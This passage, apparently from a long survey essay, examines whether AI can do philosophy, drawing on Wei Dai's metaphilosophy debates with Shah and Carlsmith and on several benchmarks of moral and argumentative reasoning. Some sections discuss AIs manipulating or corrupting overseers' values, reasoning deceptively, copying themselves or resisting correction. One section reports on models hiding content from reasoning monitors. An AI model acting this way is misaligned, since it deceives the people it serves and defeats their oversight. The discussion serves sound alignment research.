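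One response is to let the person reflect for longer, until her views have probably settled, but that helps only if considering the arguments in different orders would eventually lead her to the same view. A more promising response is for her to use the computer to simulate copies of herself who each consider the arguments in a different order, to find out how much the order matters. She would still have to decide what to report if half the copies said 1 and half said 0. She could report 0.5, or only what all the copies accept, but this is another philosophical choice that the code leaves to her.

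Another risk is that the AI influences her. If she tries to predict what the AI will do, it could adopt a policy that leads her to choose easily satisfied values when she predicts it. She could avoid this by never reasoning about the AI, but then she would judge its actions without considering what it is likely to do.

### Whether a corrigible AI could help

The most detailed reply to Dai came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in the comments on the 2019 post. Shah was most optimistic about the scenario in which AIs accept correction and enough of their overseers care about philosophy. Dai answered that AIs might corrupt people's values before those people had solved any philosophical problems. Someone might deliberately use AI to manipulate others, or an AI could corrupt its overseer's values by accident, since even asking her a question might change them.

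Shah thought a careful overseer could warn the AI about this, and the AI could then avoid the risky questions until the two had developed a theory of how values become corrupted. He considered deliberate manipulation mainly a problem of incentives, which policy might solve. Dai replied that competition would push companies to sell AIs that did what customers wanted, and many customers would not be careful. If the AIs answered to the companies instead, the people running those companies would have enormous power, which might corrupt them too. Shah agreed that this was a problem.

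Dai and Shah disagreed most about whether a corrigible AI could help solve metaphilosophy. Shah saw no reason why it couldn't, and thought the work should only get easier with its help. Dai pointed out that understanding philosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time they build such an AI, the AI probably won't help much with it either, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology.

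Shah did not think this followed. He argued that people are only just capable of philosophy, so an AI might have more room to improve on them in philosophy than in engineering. It could also learn from the large amount of philosophical writing online. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai gave two reasons to expect philosophy to fall behind anyway. Scientists and engineers can test an AI's ideas with experiments, which helps keep technological progress on course, but philosophers have no equivalent test. Companies will also invest more in technical ability because customers will pay more for it.

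Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter he was writing, although he remained optimistic. Dai conceded that because humans developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, AIs might develop it the same way. But he asked how people would then know whether an AI was helping them with philosophy or leading them astray.

That question is also hard to answer about human philosophers, yet people still learn from them. The difference is that human philosophers argue slowly and in public, and few people would act on their conclusions at once. Another commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suggested keeping this safeguard by never acting irreversibly on a philosophical answer, but recognized that this would mean giving up enormous benefits if the answer was right.

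A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a test in which researchers could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with human reasoning that the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take an action that most of the models rated acceptable. Agreement is much easier to reach when an answer only has to be acceptable under the other models, not identical to theirs. Dai replied that all the models might fail on some class of problems that nobody had discovered and so nobody would test for. He considered it safer to protect a group of the best researchers and philosophers and let them work without time pressure.

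### Whether there is a correct method to find

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported that he was making little progress alone and that almost nobody else was working on the problem. He described four people he knew in AI safety. One expected the first advanced AI to make accurate emulations of people and leave philosophical questions to them. Another had an idea for making AIs good at philosophy but was too busy to write it up. The third thought about the problem in the background, and the fourth considered it important but was better suited to other work.

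A commenter whom others in the discussion call Connor gave a different reason for the lack of interest. He thought people reason badly when they go for long without feedback from the world, and he expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone. He also doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, just as he doubted that there are correct preferences.

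The point about feedback fits the history of science well, but it is hard to name an experiment or a company whose success would show whether Thomson was right in 1985 or in 2008. When Dai asked Connor which philosophical questions he expected to clear up this way, Connor mentioned practical decision-making and his own values, which are quite different from the questions that worry Dai.

On the second point, Dai said he had considered the possibility himself and wished more people would study it. Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* said it might make Dai's problem more urgent. If there is no correct method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which methods they endorse before handing the work to something smarter than they are.

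Dai had said that he wanted to know how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, since people often do it badly. A third commenter thought that people could apply a general theory of how one ought to act to philosophy itself. If lying is wrong in general, for example, it is also wrong in philosophy. People need philosophy to develop such a theory, but they could use an early version of each to improve the other, as programmers use an early version of a compiler (a program that translates code) to build a better one. This method resembles reflective equilibrium and has the same weakness. A programmer can check whether the new compiler translates correctly, but a reasoner who starts with a bad theory may only make it more consistent.

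### Dai's position in 2025 and 2026

Dai has not become more hopeful about a quick solution. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, includes metaphilosophy, the foundations of ethics, and problems in coherent extrapolated volition and corrigibility. Legibilizing a problem means making it clear enough for other people to recognize. He has also called for more philosophers to explain such problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, because working on them directly is very hard.

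In a comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai estimates that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by comparable subjects such as the philosophy of mathematics. He suggests that defending people against manipulation by AI may require a solution, because people would need to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Without a long pause in AI development, the solution might come too late. In 2013 he likewise wanted people to enhance human intelligence before building an AI of this kind.

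In another comment, Dai says that success would require people to know the right way to reflect on questions such as what to value, and a solution so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it. He also thinks that people adopt moral views partly to gain status and seldom admit it. That makes agreement harder and gives another reason to distrust human judgment used as a black box.

*Could AI help solve philosophy*, from the research group Forethought, introduces a 2026 interview with Dai by Forethought's Fin Moorhouse. They discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of advanced AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai expects a gap for the reasons he gave Shah, that philosophy lacks experiments and that customers pay for other things.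 The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, argues that people do not need to solve philosophy first.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, another Forethought publication, makes a case for optimism. Its pseudonymous author, Bentham's Bulldog, sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution never selected them for it, so AI developers, who can aim for it directly, should be able to do at least as well. But this assumes that people can recognize philosophical knowledge when they see it, which Dai doubts.

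One of the plans that Bentham's Bulldog describes relies on people being better at recognizing good philosophy than at producing it. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the graders agree with the conclusions. The resulting AIs are slightly better than their teachers and grade the next generation, and so on. In Dai's terms, this plan repeatedly optimizes for success as judged by an evaluator. If the human graders are too easily persuaded by a certain kind of clever argument, each generation could make the problem worse. Bentham's Bulldog also recognizes that a perfect utilitarian and a perfect follower of Kant might reason equally well and still disagree.

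The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a plan to supply the missing experiments. As Bentham's Bulldog explains it, developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. The developers would then test which AIs do best on questions whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask those AIs about philosophy.

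This would give people a reason to prefer some settings to others, which the formal models of reflective equilibrium don't provide. Different sets of weights separate Thomson's 1985 position from her 2008 one. If one set were clearly better at predicting experiments, that would be some evidence for using it in ethics.

The evidence would be weak if favoring simple theories works less well in ethics than in physics, and nobody can check whether it does. Good settings also cannot make up for bad starting points, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. An AI could forecast very well and still start with the random killer's moral judgments. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training for accuracy on checkable questions would also improve an AI's moral intuitions by removing common biases, such as the failure to grasp very large numbers. Removing those biases would help an AI that cares about suffering count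 the victims correctly, but it would not give an AI with the killer's judgments a reason to care about them.

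## Language models that learn to philosophize from examples

A language model can do philosophy without anyone having written down how. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of it philosophy, and then adjust it using feedback on its answers. The method it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. In Wei Dai's terms this is mostly a black box, although the developers' choice of examples and feedback reflects some view of what good philosophy is. If language models trained this way reasoned well enough, people might not need to fill the gaps in the formal models.

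### From imitating Dennett to publishing papers

In a 2023 experiment, researchers further trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. A survey, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), concludes from such work that GPT-3 could write text comparable to a professional philosopher's, at least for non-specialist readers. But a model that sounds like Dennett may not be able to defend a view he never discussed.

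In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, also from 2023, Clay and Ontiveros expected AI tools to help philosophers find literature, formalize arguments and practice against simulated opponents. They set aside AI that does philosophy by itself. A year later, in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl doubted that the models of the time could do philosophy by themselves. The models struggled to apply familiar patterns of argument to new subjects, and when he had several of them debate, they mostly repeated commonplaces.

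He thought they could still map what philosophers had already written. He used two language models to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and record whether each author argued for or against them. Someone building a sentence pool for the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model could start from such a list, though it would contain only published views.

Models have improved a great deal since. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that peer-reviewed philosophy journals have published AI-written articles. *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, who thinks that a model with a little human guidance can produce a typical publishable paper in a few hours. The post calls this hyperbole and objects that language models handle primary sources badly,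 which matters because philosophers care about what Descartes actually wrote.

Publication is weak evidence that a philosophy paper is right, since journals publish papers on both sides of most questions. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, is optimistic about the technology but knows of no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem.

Expert opinion is also hard to interpret. Yibo Meng and colleagues had 16 philosophy scholars assess anonymized answers and interviewed them over three years. According to Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, the scholars increasingly recognized AI's formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. Without an agreed standard of success, it is difficult to tell whether they had learned what the models lacked or had raised their standards to exclude the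 models.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, look for a standard that people could share even when they disagree about the answer. They study what they call conceptual questions. These have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them through argument. They assume that experts can judge arguments more easily than conclusions. For example, someone who doesn't know whether utilitarianism is true can still see that the trolley problem is a more central objection to it than a puzzle about infinite amounts of happiness.

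Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other topics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures, including how central its target is to the text, how successfully it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct. They also gave an overall score.

An argument in one of the texts is meant to derive a moral duty from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1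 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models worked examples first prevented some but not all of these failures.

More capable models generally matched the human ratings better, but writing out their reasoning before answering did not usually help. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of argument skills, also found that judging an argument's quality was the hardest skill for language models. In those tests, however, models judged quality best when they wrote out their reasoning. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't establish whether written reasoning helps with philosophy in particular.

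Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and no other rater covered more than 211. A model that matches the ratings is therefore mostly matching one person's judgment. It could also do well by recognizing styles, because the team's long critiques were almost always strong and model-written critiques, about half of the total, were disproportionately weak.

Still, Dai thought an AI might learn to evaluate arguments from examples of human evaluations, which this dataset provides. A model could learn much less from it about how to invent a new case, as Thomson did in 2008.

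### Scoring the reasoning on moral dilemmas

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others, the model itself has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, for a total of 23,018. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important to include, to −3, for something critically damaging. A second expert reviewed every list. Another language model then checked which criteria each model's reasoning met. The grading model scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders.

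The table shows the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied, and the lowest and highest shares for any one model.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Explaining how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
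| Helping the person or agent decide what to do | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The language models did worst at weighing considerations against each other. Formal models of reflective equilibrium handle trade-offs with weights that somebody has to choose, and philosophers seldom explain how they make trade-offs, so it is not surprising that language models learn this skill poorly from text. The models tested were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer ones may well do better. But progress in mathematics and coding doesn't guarantee this, because scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with scores on tests of those skills.

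The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families with several sizes. *MoReBench* suggests that smaller models meet more criteria because they write out more steps, while larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. After a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families, so the uncorrected score partly measures how much a model writes.

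The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To test this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result is encouraging. Good essays defending Thomson's 1985 and 2008 positions could therefore score equally well. Training on such criteria could make models more careful without leading them to the same answer.

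A further 150 cases required the models to reason within a particular moral theory. They met 65.9% of the standard for Kant's ethics and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain. *MoReBench* suggests that the difference may arise because academic writing contains more of the first two. A model that applies some theories better than others may give those theories an advantage when it compares them, even if it doesn't favor them.

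### Revising definitions against counterexamples

Reflective equilibrium also requires a reasoner to revise her views. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested a similar process of revision on definitions. One copy of a model proposes a counterexample to a definition, another copy repairs the definition, and the two steps repeat. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

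A model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun with the example of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Five human raters and Claude Opus 4.5, which acted as a judge, accepted this counterexample. Another counterexample involved children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they did not think this was a game, but Opus accepted it, citing how psychologists and game theorists use the word.

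Across 60 counterexamples, the human raters accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. The raters were the philosopher Drucker, the linguist Mahowald, and three graduate students in philosophy. They often disagreed with each other too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples.

In longer runs, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. These figures rely on Opus as the judge, so the true share of valid counterexamples is probably lower. Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help.

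Some definitions also kept changing back and forth. In runs that used only Opus, the requirement that an expert understand principles as well as know facts appeared and disappeared about four times per run. The process had no rule for stopping when a definition was good enough.

The design may have caused part of the problem. Goodman would let a reasoner resolve a conflict by keeping the rule and giving up the verdict, but here the second model always had to revise the definition, so a bad counterexample led to an unnecessary revision. Drucker and Mahowald told the models not to just list exceptions, but the definitions became more like lists anyway. Such a list would score lower on systematicity in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model.

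A loop that let models reject counterexamples and rewarded simpler definitions might do better, especially with newer models. Philosophers have also improved their definitions over decades, and Drucker and Mahowald did not test how well people would do in a few quick rounds.

### Training without a checker

Mathematicians have a much better test of success than philosophers. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version that the proof assistant Lean can check.

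Developers can use such a checker to train a model without anyone having to understand the proofs. The model attempts a problem many times, the checker identifies the attempts that work, and the developers adjust the model to make similar attempts more likely.

A proof checker can matter a lot when proofs are hard to read. Earlier the same month, OpenAI released 337 results on open mathematical problems. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the writing impossible to read without AI help but thought people had a lot to learn from it. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem if a checker confirms its proof, even when the proof is unreadable, but people have to understand a philosophical argument to judge it.

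For philosophy, developers have to use human graders or another model as the judge. In Drucker and Mahowald's results, human raters rejected the counterexamples that Opus accepted in 53% of their individual verdicts. This suggests that a model trained with Opus as the judge would often be rewarded for counterexamples that people reject, and would learn to produce more of them.

Human graders have their own weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues warn that training a model to please users can worsen its judgment. They add that safety training could make the model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers need to do. Dai expects philosophical ability to fall behind technical ability partly because philosophy lacks a reliable test.

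Strohmaier thinks AI can make progress despite this. Some areas of philosophy, such as decision theory and formal epistemology, allow a good deal of checking. In these areas, an AI could formalize many published theories and search for counterexamples to all of them. Questions across philosophy also depend on each other, and an AI can follow far more of these connections than a person can. In areas without firm conclusions, he expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium.

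The recent work on Gödel's argument supports the first part of this, since AI agents settled several formal questions within days. The second part may be less useful than it sounds, because in Freivogel's simulations every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another. A map of the possible equilibria might therefore not rule out any answer to a question.

Clay and Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that combines language models with explicit records. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes the system as developing arguments and objections and keeping them for later use. Each argument includes its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can challenge that claim, and Lean checks the arguments that the system has formalized.

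This would let readers inspect much more of the reasoning than an ordinary essay does. The prototype already processes about 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day. But Clay is still asking philosophers to help define success for the philosophy it produces. In mathematics, Lean provides much of the standard for success.

### Reasons to expect good philosophy anyway

Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI may become good at finding philosophical answers, even though people generally cannot verify them. On this view, current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than doctoral students. If they just keep improving, they should become better than the best philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely. Such AIs might not solve the deepest problems, but they could make more sensible decisions than people do.

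A more ambitious possibility is that philosophical ability comes with general intelligence. People can do philosophy because they can reason in general, and an AI trained to reason well about everything else might be able to do philosophy too.

One could object that people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this wouldn't explain what people know about other philosophical subjects, such as the nature of time. And if moral truths do depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI could find them by working out what those values would be. This second reply assumes there is a single set of values to find, but there may be several if the order in which people hear arguments changes their conclusions.

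Another worry is that an AI that cannot feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog expects models to learn human intuitions from human text, and points out that current models' answers already reflect the view that pointless intense pain is bad. If learning from text isn't enough, people could try to build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. The appeal to human text is convincing for familiar cases, but less so for questions that human writers have hardly considered, such as how to compare the suffering of very different kinds of minds, and people would most want help with those questions.

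Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training AIs by several different methods and trusting them where they agree. This could expose mistakes specific to one method. But if all the models learned from much the same text, they might share the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to make quick progress in philosophy once it has the ability, because philosophy needs no experiments. The lack of experiments also makes it harder to notice when AI is moving quickly in the wrong direction. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) treats disposition as a separate issue, since even a capable AI might not be disposed to use its ability well.

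The argument gives good reason to expect models that argue better than most philosophers, but less reason to expect that people could tell whether those models' conclusions were true.

### Whether people should want this

Spiegel (2026) is titled *Can we automate philosophy through AI? And should we want to?* The answer to the second question depends on what people want from philosophy.

Clay wants philosophical judgment to be available in time to inform important decisions. His example is an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests of its own abilities. The company has to decide soon, and a careful argument from a machine might be better than none.

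Justin Weinberg, who introduces Clay's post, doubts that philosophy is a way of producing answers and worries about the drive to make it efficient. A contributor to the blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects that philosophy is more like literature than science. On this view, a philosophical work expresses its writer's outlook and history, so the source of its ideas matters. Software that cannot feel or care about anything therefore has little to offer, on the contributor's account.

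These objections are strongest when the purpose of philosophy is for people to understand something. Beisbart and Brun hold that reflective equilibrium justifies understanding a subject through a theory. A user who merely accepts a machine's verdict would not gain that understanding, though she might if she worked through the machine's arguments herself. The objections have less force when a decision cannot wait. Someone who has to decide whether to shut down a program that may be suffering needs an answer.

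### Whether written reasoning shows the method

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text showed how a model reached its conclusions, people might be able to recover an explicit procedure from it, or at least notice when the model changed its method.

A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable guide to how it reasons. Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

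*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they could not easily keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

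These tests covered mathematics, and a model that can reason without writing may still write down its real reasons. But a trolley dilemma probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could reach a verdict before writing anything and then write an argument for it.

This also affects the evidence from *MoReBench*, which mainly scores the text that models write before answering. For closed models, that text is usually a summary of the original. Across a small number of models, the correlation between the quality of reasoning in this text and the quality of the final answers was only 0.47 after a correction for length, and 0.21 without it. Even a strong correlation would not show that the written steps produced the answers.

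Researchers could test this more directly. Suppose a model writes down Thomson's principle, Let Die, and concludes that the bystander must not turn the trolley. Researchers could remove the principle from the written reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes. They could also describe the same conflict in a different setting, such as a hospital, and see whether the model still follows the principle. If the principle makes no difference in either test, it probably did not determine the verdict. Such tests are unnecessary for the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, because the scores it reports determine each step.

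People also give reasons that differ from what persuaded them. Readers can still assess a philosopher's published argument, because whether the premises support the conclusion does not depend on how the philosopher arrived at it. A model's arguments can be useful in the same way even if they don't reflect how it reached its view. But someone who lets a model make decisions also needs to know what it will do in the next case, and its written principles help predict that only if it follows them.

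## Whether a written procedure could replace deference to humans

If researchers wrote down a complete method for philosophy and an AI followed it reliably, the AI could answer contested questions itself instead of deferring to people. The main argument for letting it do so is that people cannot give useful answers to some of the questions it will face.

### When asking people gives no guidance

The main example in Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is an AI that has to work out what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but Carlsmith thinks people understand the concept too poorly to say when emotional rhetoric does. An advanced AI could also predict and control people's reactions much better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers. Even an AI trained never to manipulate anyone would constantly face cases unlike any that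 people have had to judge.

Carlsmith gives three reasons why the AI might not be able to ask people about these cases. A case may be too complicated to explain, for example if it involves a million bots exchanging information in some elaborate way. There may be no time to ask. And the explanation may raise the same problem again, because the AI may know that people's answer will depend on how it describes the case.

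This could happen in ordinary situations. Suppose a woman asks an AI to help her decide whether to give a kidney to her brother. The AI predicts that she will refuse if it starts with the risks of the operation, and agree if it starts with how much her brother's life would improve. Everything it would tell her is true either way. It could ask her which order would be fair, but if it can also predict how her answer depends on the wording of that question, it has the same problem.

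The argument for replacing deference with a procedure then runs as follows:

1. Advanced AIs will face some philosophical questions that people cannot assess.
2. On some of these questions, people's answer depends on how the AI puts the question, and the AI can predict which wording leads to which answer.
3. If the AI asks anyway, it decides the answer by choosing the wording.
4. So on these questions, deference gives the AI no independent guidance.
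5. The AI has to act somehow, and a good written procedure would give it guidance that did not depend on its choice of wording.
6. So on these questions, the AI should follow such a procedure instead of deferring.

Carlsmith's example supports the first four steps, but he does not draw the conclusion.

Step 2 is plausible, since even professional philosophers judge cases differently depending on the order they see them in. Step 3 is weaker, because the AI could describe the case both ways, to one person or to two groups, and report whether the answers differ. If the answers agree, people have given the AI some guidance after all. If they differ, the woman learns that her decision depends on which facts she hears first, and she may want to think longer. But this doesn't help when nobody can understand the case or there is no time to ask.

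Step 6 goes further than the earlier steps allow. Deference includes accepting correction, and people can correct an AI without being able to answer its question. If many donors later regretted their decisions, a hospital could stop using the AI even if it had no theory of manipulation. The argument therefore supports giving the AI a procedure for cases where asking is useless, but not letting it resist correction afterward. However, an AI that can influence people's answers may also be able to influence whether they complain, so the hospital would need information that did not come through the AI.

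### Extending concepts in a human way

Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, but the essay gives only his own views. He describes philosophy as partly a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn a concept such as honesty from a limited range of situations and have to work out how it applies in new ones. Philosophers typically do this through reflective equilibrium (RE). Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem out-of-distribution generalization, which means getting a model to behave well on inputs unlike its training data.

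Carlsmith thinks safety depends on this partly because developers have to test an AI in safe situations, and the good behavior they see there has to carry over to the first situation in which the AI could do serious harm. He also expects AI to change the world so much that people will have to extend many of their concepts, probably with AI's help.

He wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy and does not require it to be correct, because he is not sure that every philosophical question has a correct answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be several ways to extend existing moral practice to this question, none of them objectively right. People could still care a great deal that an AI extends their concepts the way they would, even if they cannot say how they would do it. If so, teaching an AI philosophy may be more like bringing it up in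 a culture than like teaching it mathematics.

In the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, somebody has to choose how much weight to give simplicity relative to fit. If ethics doesn't determine a correct weight, the designers of a written procedure can only look for the one that people would endorse on reflection. Different people may endorse different weights, and one person's choice may depend on which arguments she hears first. Carlsmith accepts that people may reflect in different ways. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do with the familiar question of whose values it should have, and leaves both open.

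One commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, because the method may itself be a philosophical mistake. Carlsmith stays neutral by saying only that philosophers typically work this way, but the writer of a procedure would have to choose reflective equilibrium or some other method. An AI that followed the procedure strictly would keep using that method even if philosophers later abandoned it.

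### Ability and disposition

Carlsmith divides the task of building such AIs into two parts, capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do the sort of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does philosophy that way. He expects capability to come eventually, because an AI that is better than people at everything will also be better at predicting how they would extend their own concepts. He therefore worries more about disposition, though he adds that how early the capability arrives may matter.

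A written procedure could help with capability by specifying what the AI should do, but it would not ensure that the AI did it. Running the procedure as an ordinary program outside the model would guarantee that the computer followed the rules. The model could still influence the answer if it drafted the sentences and arguments that go into the program, and it could ignore the answer. If the model only claimed to be following the procedure, its written reasoning would not reliably show that it was.

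Carlsmith has another reason to worry about disposition. An AI could start out committed to honesty, reflect on it, and conclude that honesty is misguided or that something else matters more. It might then begin to deceive people. RE allows this because it protects no commitment from revision.

### Building safe AIs first

Unlike Dai, Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve the deep philosophical questions before they build advanced AI, or even know what procedure would solve them. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and never go rogue, meaning they don't escape human control or act against it. People can then use those AIs for help with the harder problems.

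He gives several reasons to think that safe AIs need only a limited amount of philosophy. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing people, secretly copying itself to other computers or lying about its motives, are easy to recognize as unacceptable. An AI also doesn't need exactly the human concept of honesty. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the situations that matter, and an AI with a somewhat inhuman idea of it might be too.

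Carlsmith also argues that a concept in an AI's goals only has to withstand the pressure that the particular AI puts on it. He disagrees with some early writers on AI alignment, who held that any such concept must survive extreme pressure. An AI that tried to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, might produce strange objects that barely count as paperclips. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behavior, without trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to search for strange borderline cases.

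Finally, people already get many philosophical questions wrong and carry on. Carlsmith's examples range from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. Such mistakes can do great harm, but he thinks they threaten the whole future only if they become permanent. He worries more about early decisions on settling space or governing the world, which might be hard to undo.

In the first stage of his plan, people use safe AIs for work that does not require very human-like judgment, such as experiments on how to align other AIs. More controversially, he would also have them write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In the second stage, these AIs would help people handle the questions that do require human-like judgment, perhaps by helping to build more human-like AIs, helping to emulate human brains, or finding ways for ordinary people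 to take part in the decisions.

Carlsmith recognizes that manipulation may not fit this plan. People might leave questions about space until the second stage, but the AIs that help with first-stage research may already be able to manipulate the researchers, so those AIs would need a good enough concept of manipulation from the start. If only a very human-like concept is good enough, they would need at the beginning something the plan is supposed to produce later. A rougher concept might do if the first AIs are not very persuasive, or if researchers limit how they communicate. But a commenter on the essay thought any world where this problem arose would be "absurdly dangerous".

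To prepare AIs for the philosophical work, Carlsmith would train them on good examples of people extending a concept while facing a real decision. Academic papers rarely provide such examples. He would use the best human judges of philosophical reasoning, then develop techniques to help them judge reasoning they could not have produced or checked unaided. He would also look inside the models to see how they reason.

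He also proposes letting AIs reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting where researchers could observe them. This would test real models somewhat as Freivogel's simulations tested an artificial one. Researchers could start many copies with the same views, give them the same arguments in different orders, and count how many positions they reached. Wide disagreement would be a good reason not to let any one copy decide an important question. Agreement would be less informative, since copies of one model could share a mistake.

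### Dai's reply

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that it did not take the difficulties seriously enough. He repeated his concerns that philosophy has no reliable test and that an AI could exploit mistakes in human judgments. He added that techniques for helping people oversee more capable AIs have been disappointing so far, at least in public reports, and may work especially badly in philosophy. He asked what would happen if AIs became better than people at most things but remained worse at philosophy, or did it in a distorted way. It seemed to him that it would be too late to stop by then.

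Carlsmith accepts much of this diagnosis. He notes that even forecasters eventually find out whether their predictions were right, whereas ethicists never get such feedback. He and Dai mainly disagree about how long people can safely leave the problem unsolved. Carlsmith expects most mistakes to be reversible as long as AIs follow instructions. But people have to recognize a mistake while they can still give useful instructions, and they may not recognize that they have been manipulated.

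Dai's more basic objection is that philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. Developers could teach an AI the philosophy of one tradition, which would impose it on everyone else, or they could try to reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, mistakes included. Dai finds neither option acceptable, nor a compromise between them. A written procedure wouldn't avoid this choice, but people in other traditions could find its weights and starting judgments and object to them.

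Dai later added that there might be a narrow way to stop in time. The AIs would have to realize that they were bad at philosophy and understand why this made it dangerous to continue. He doubts that they will do so by default, but thinks this lack of awareness may be easier to fix than bad philosophy. A procedure could help even if nobody trusted its answers. If small changes to the weights or to the order of the arguments reversed a verdict, an AI would have a specific reason to say that it didn't know and leave the decision to people.

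### Three ways to handle the kidney decision

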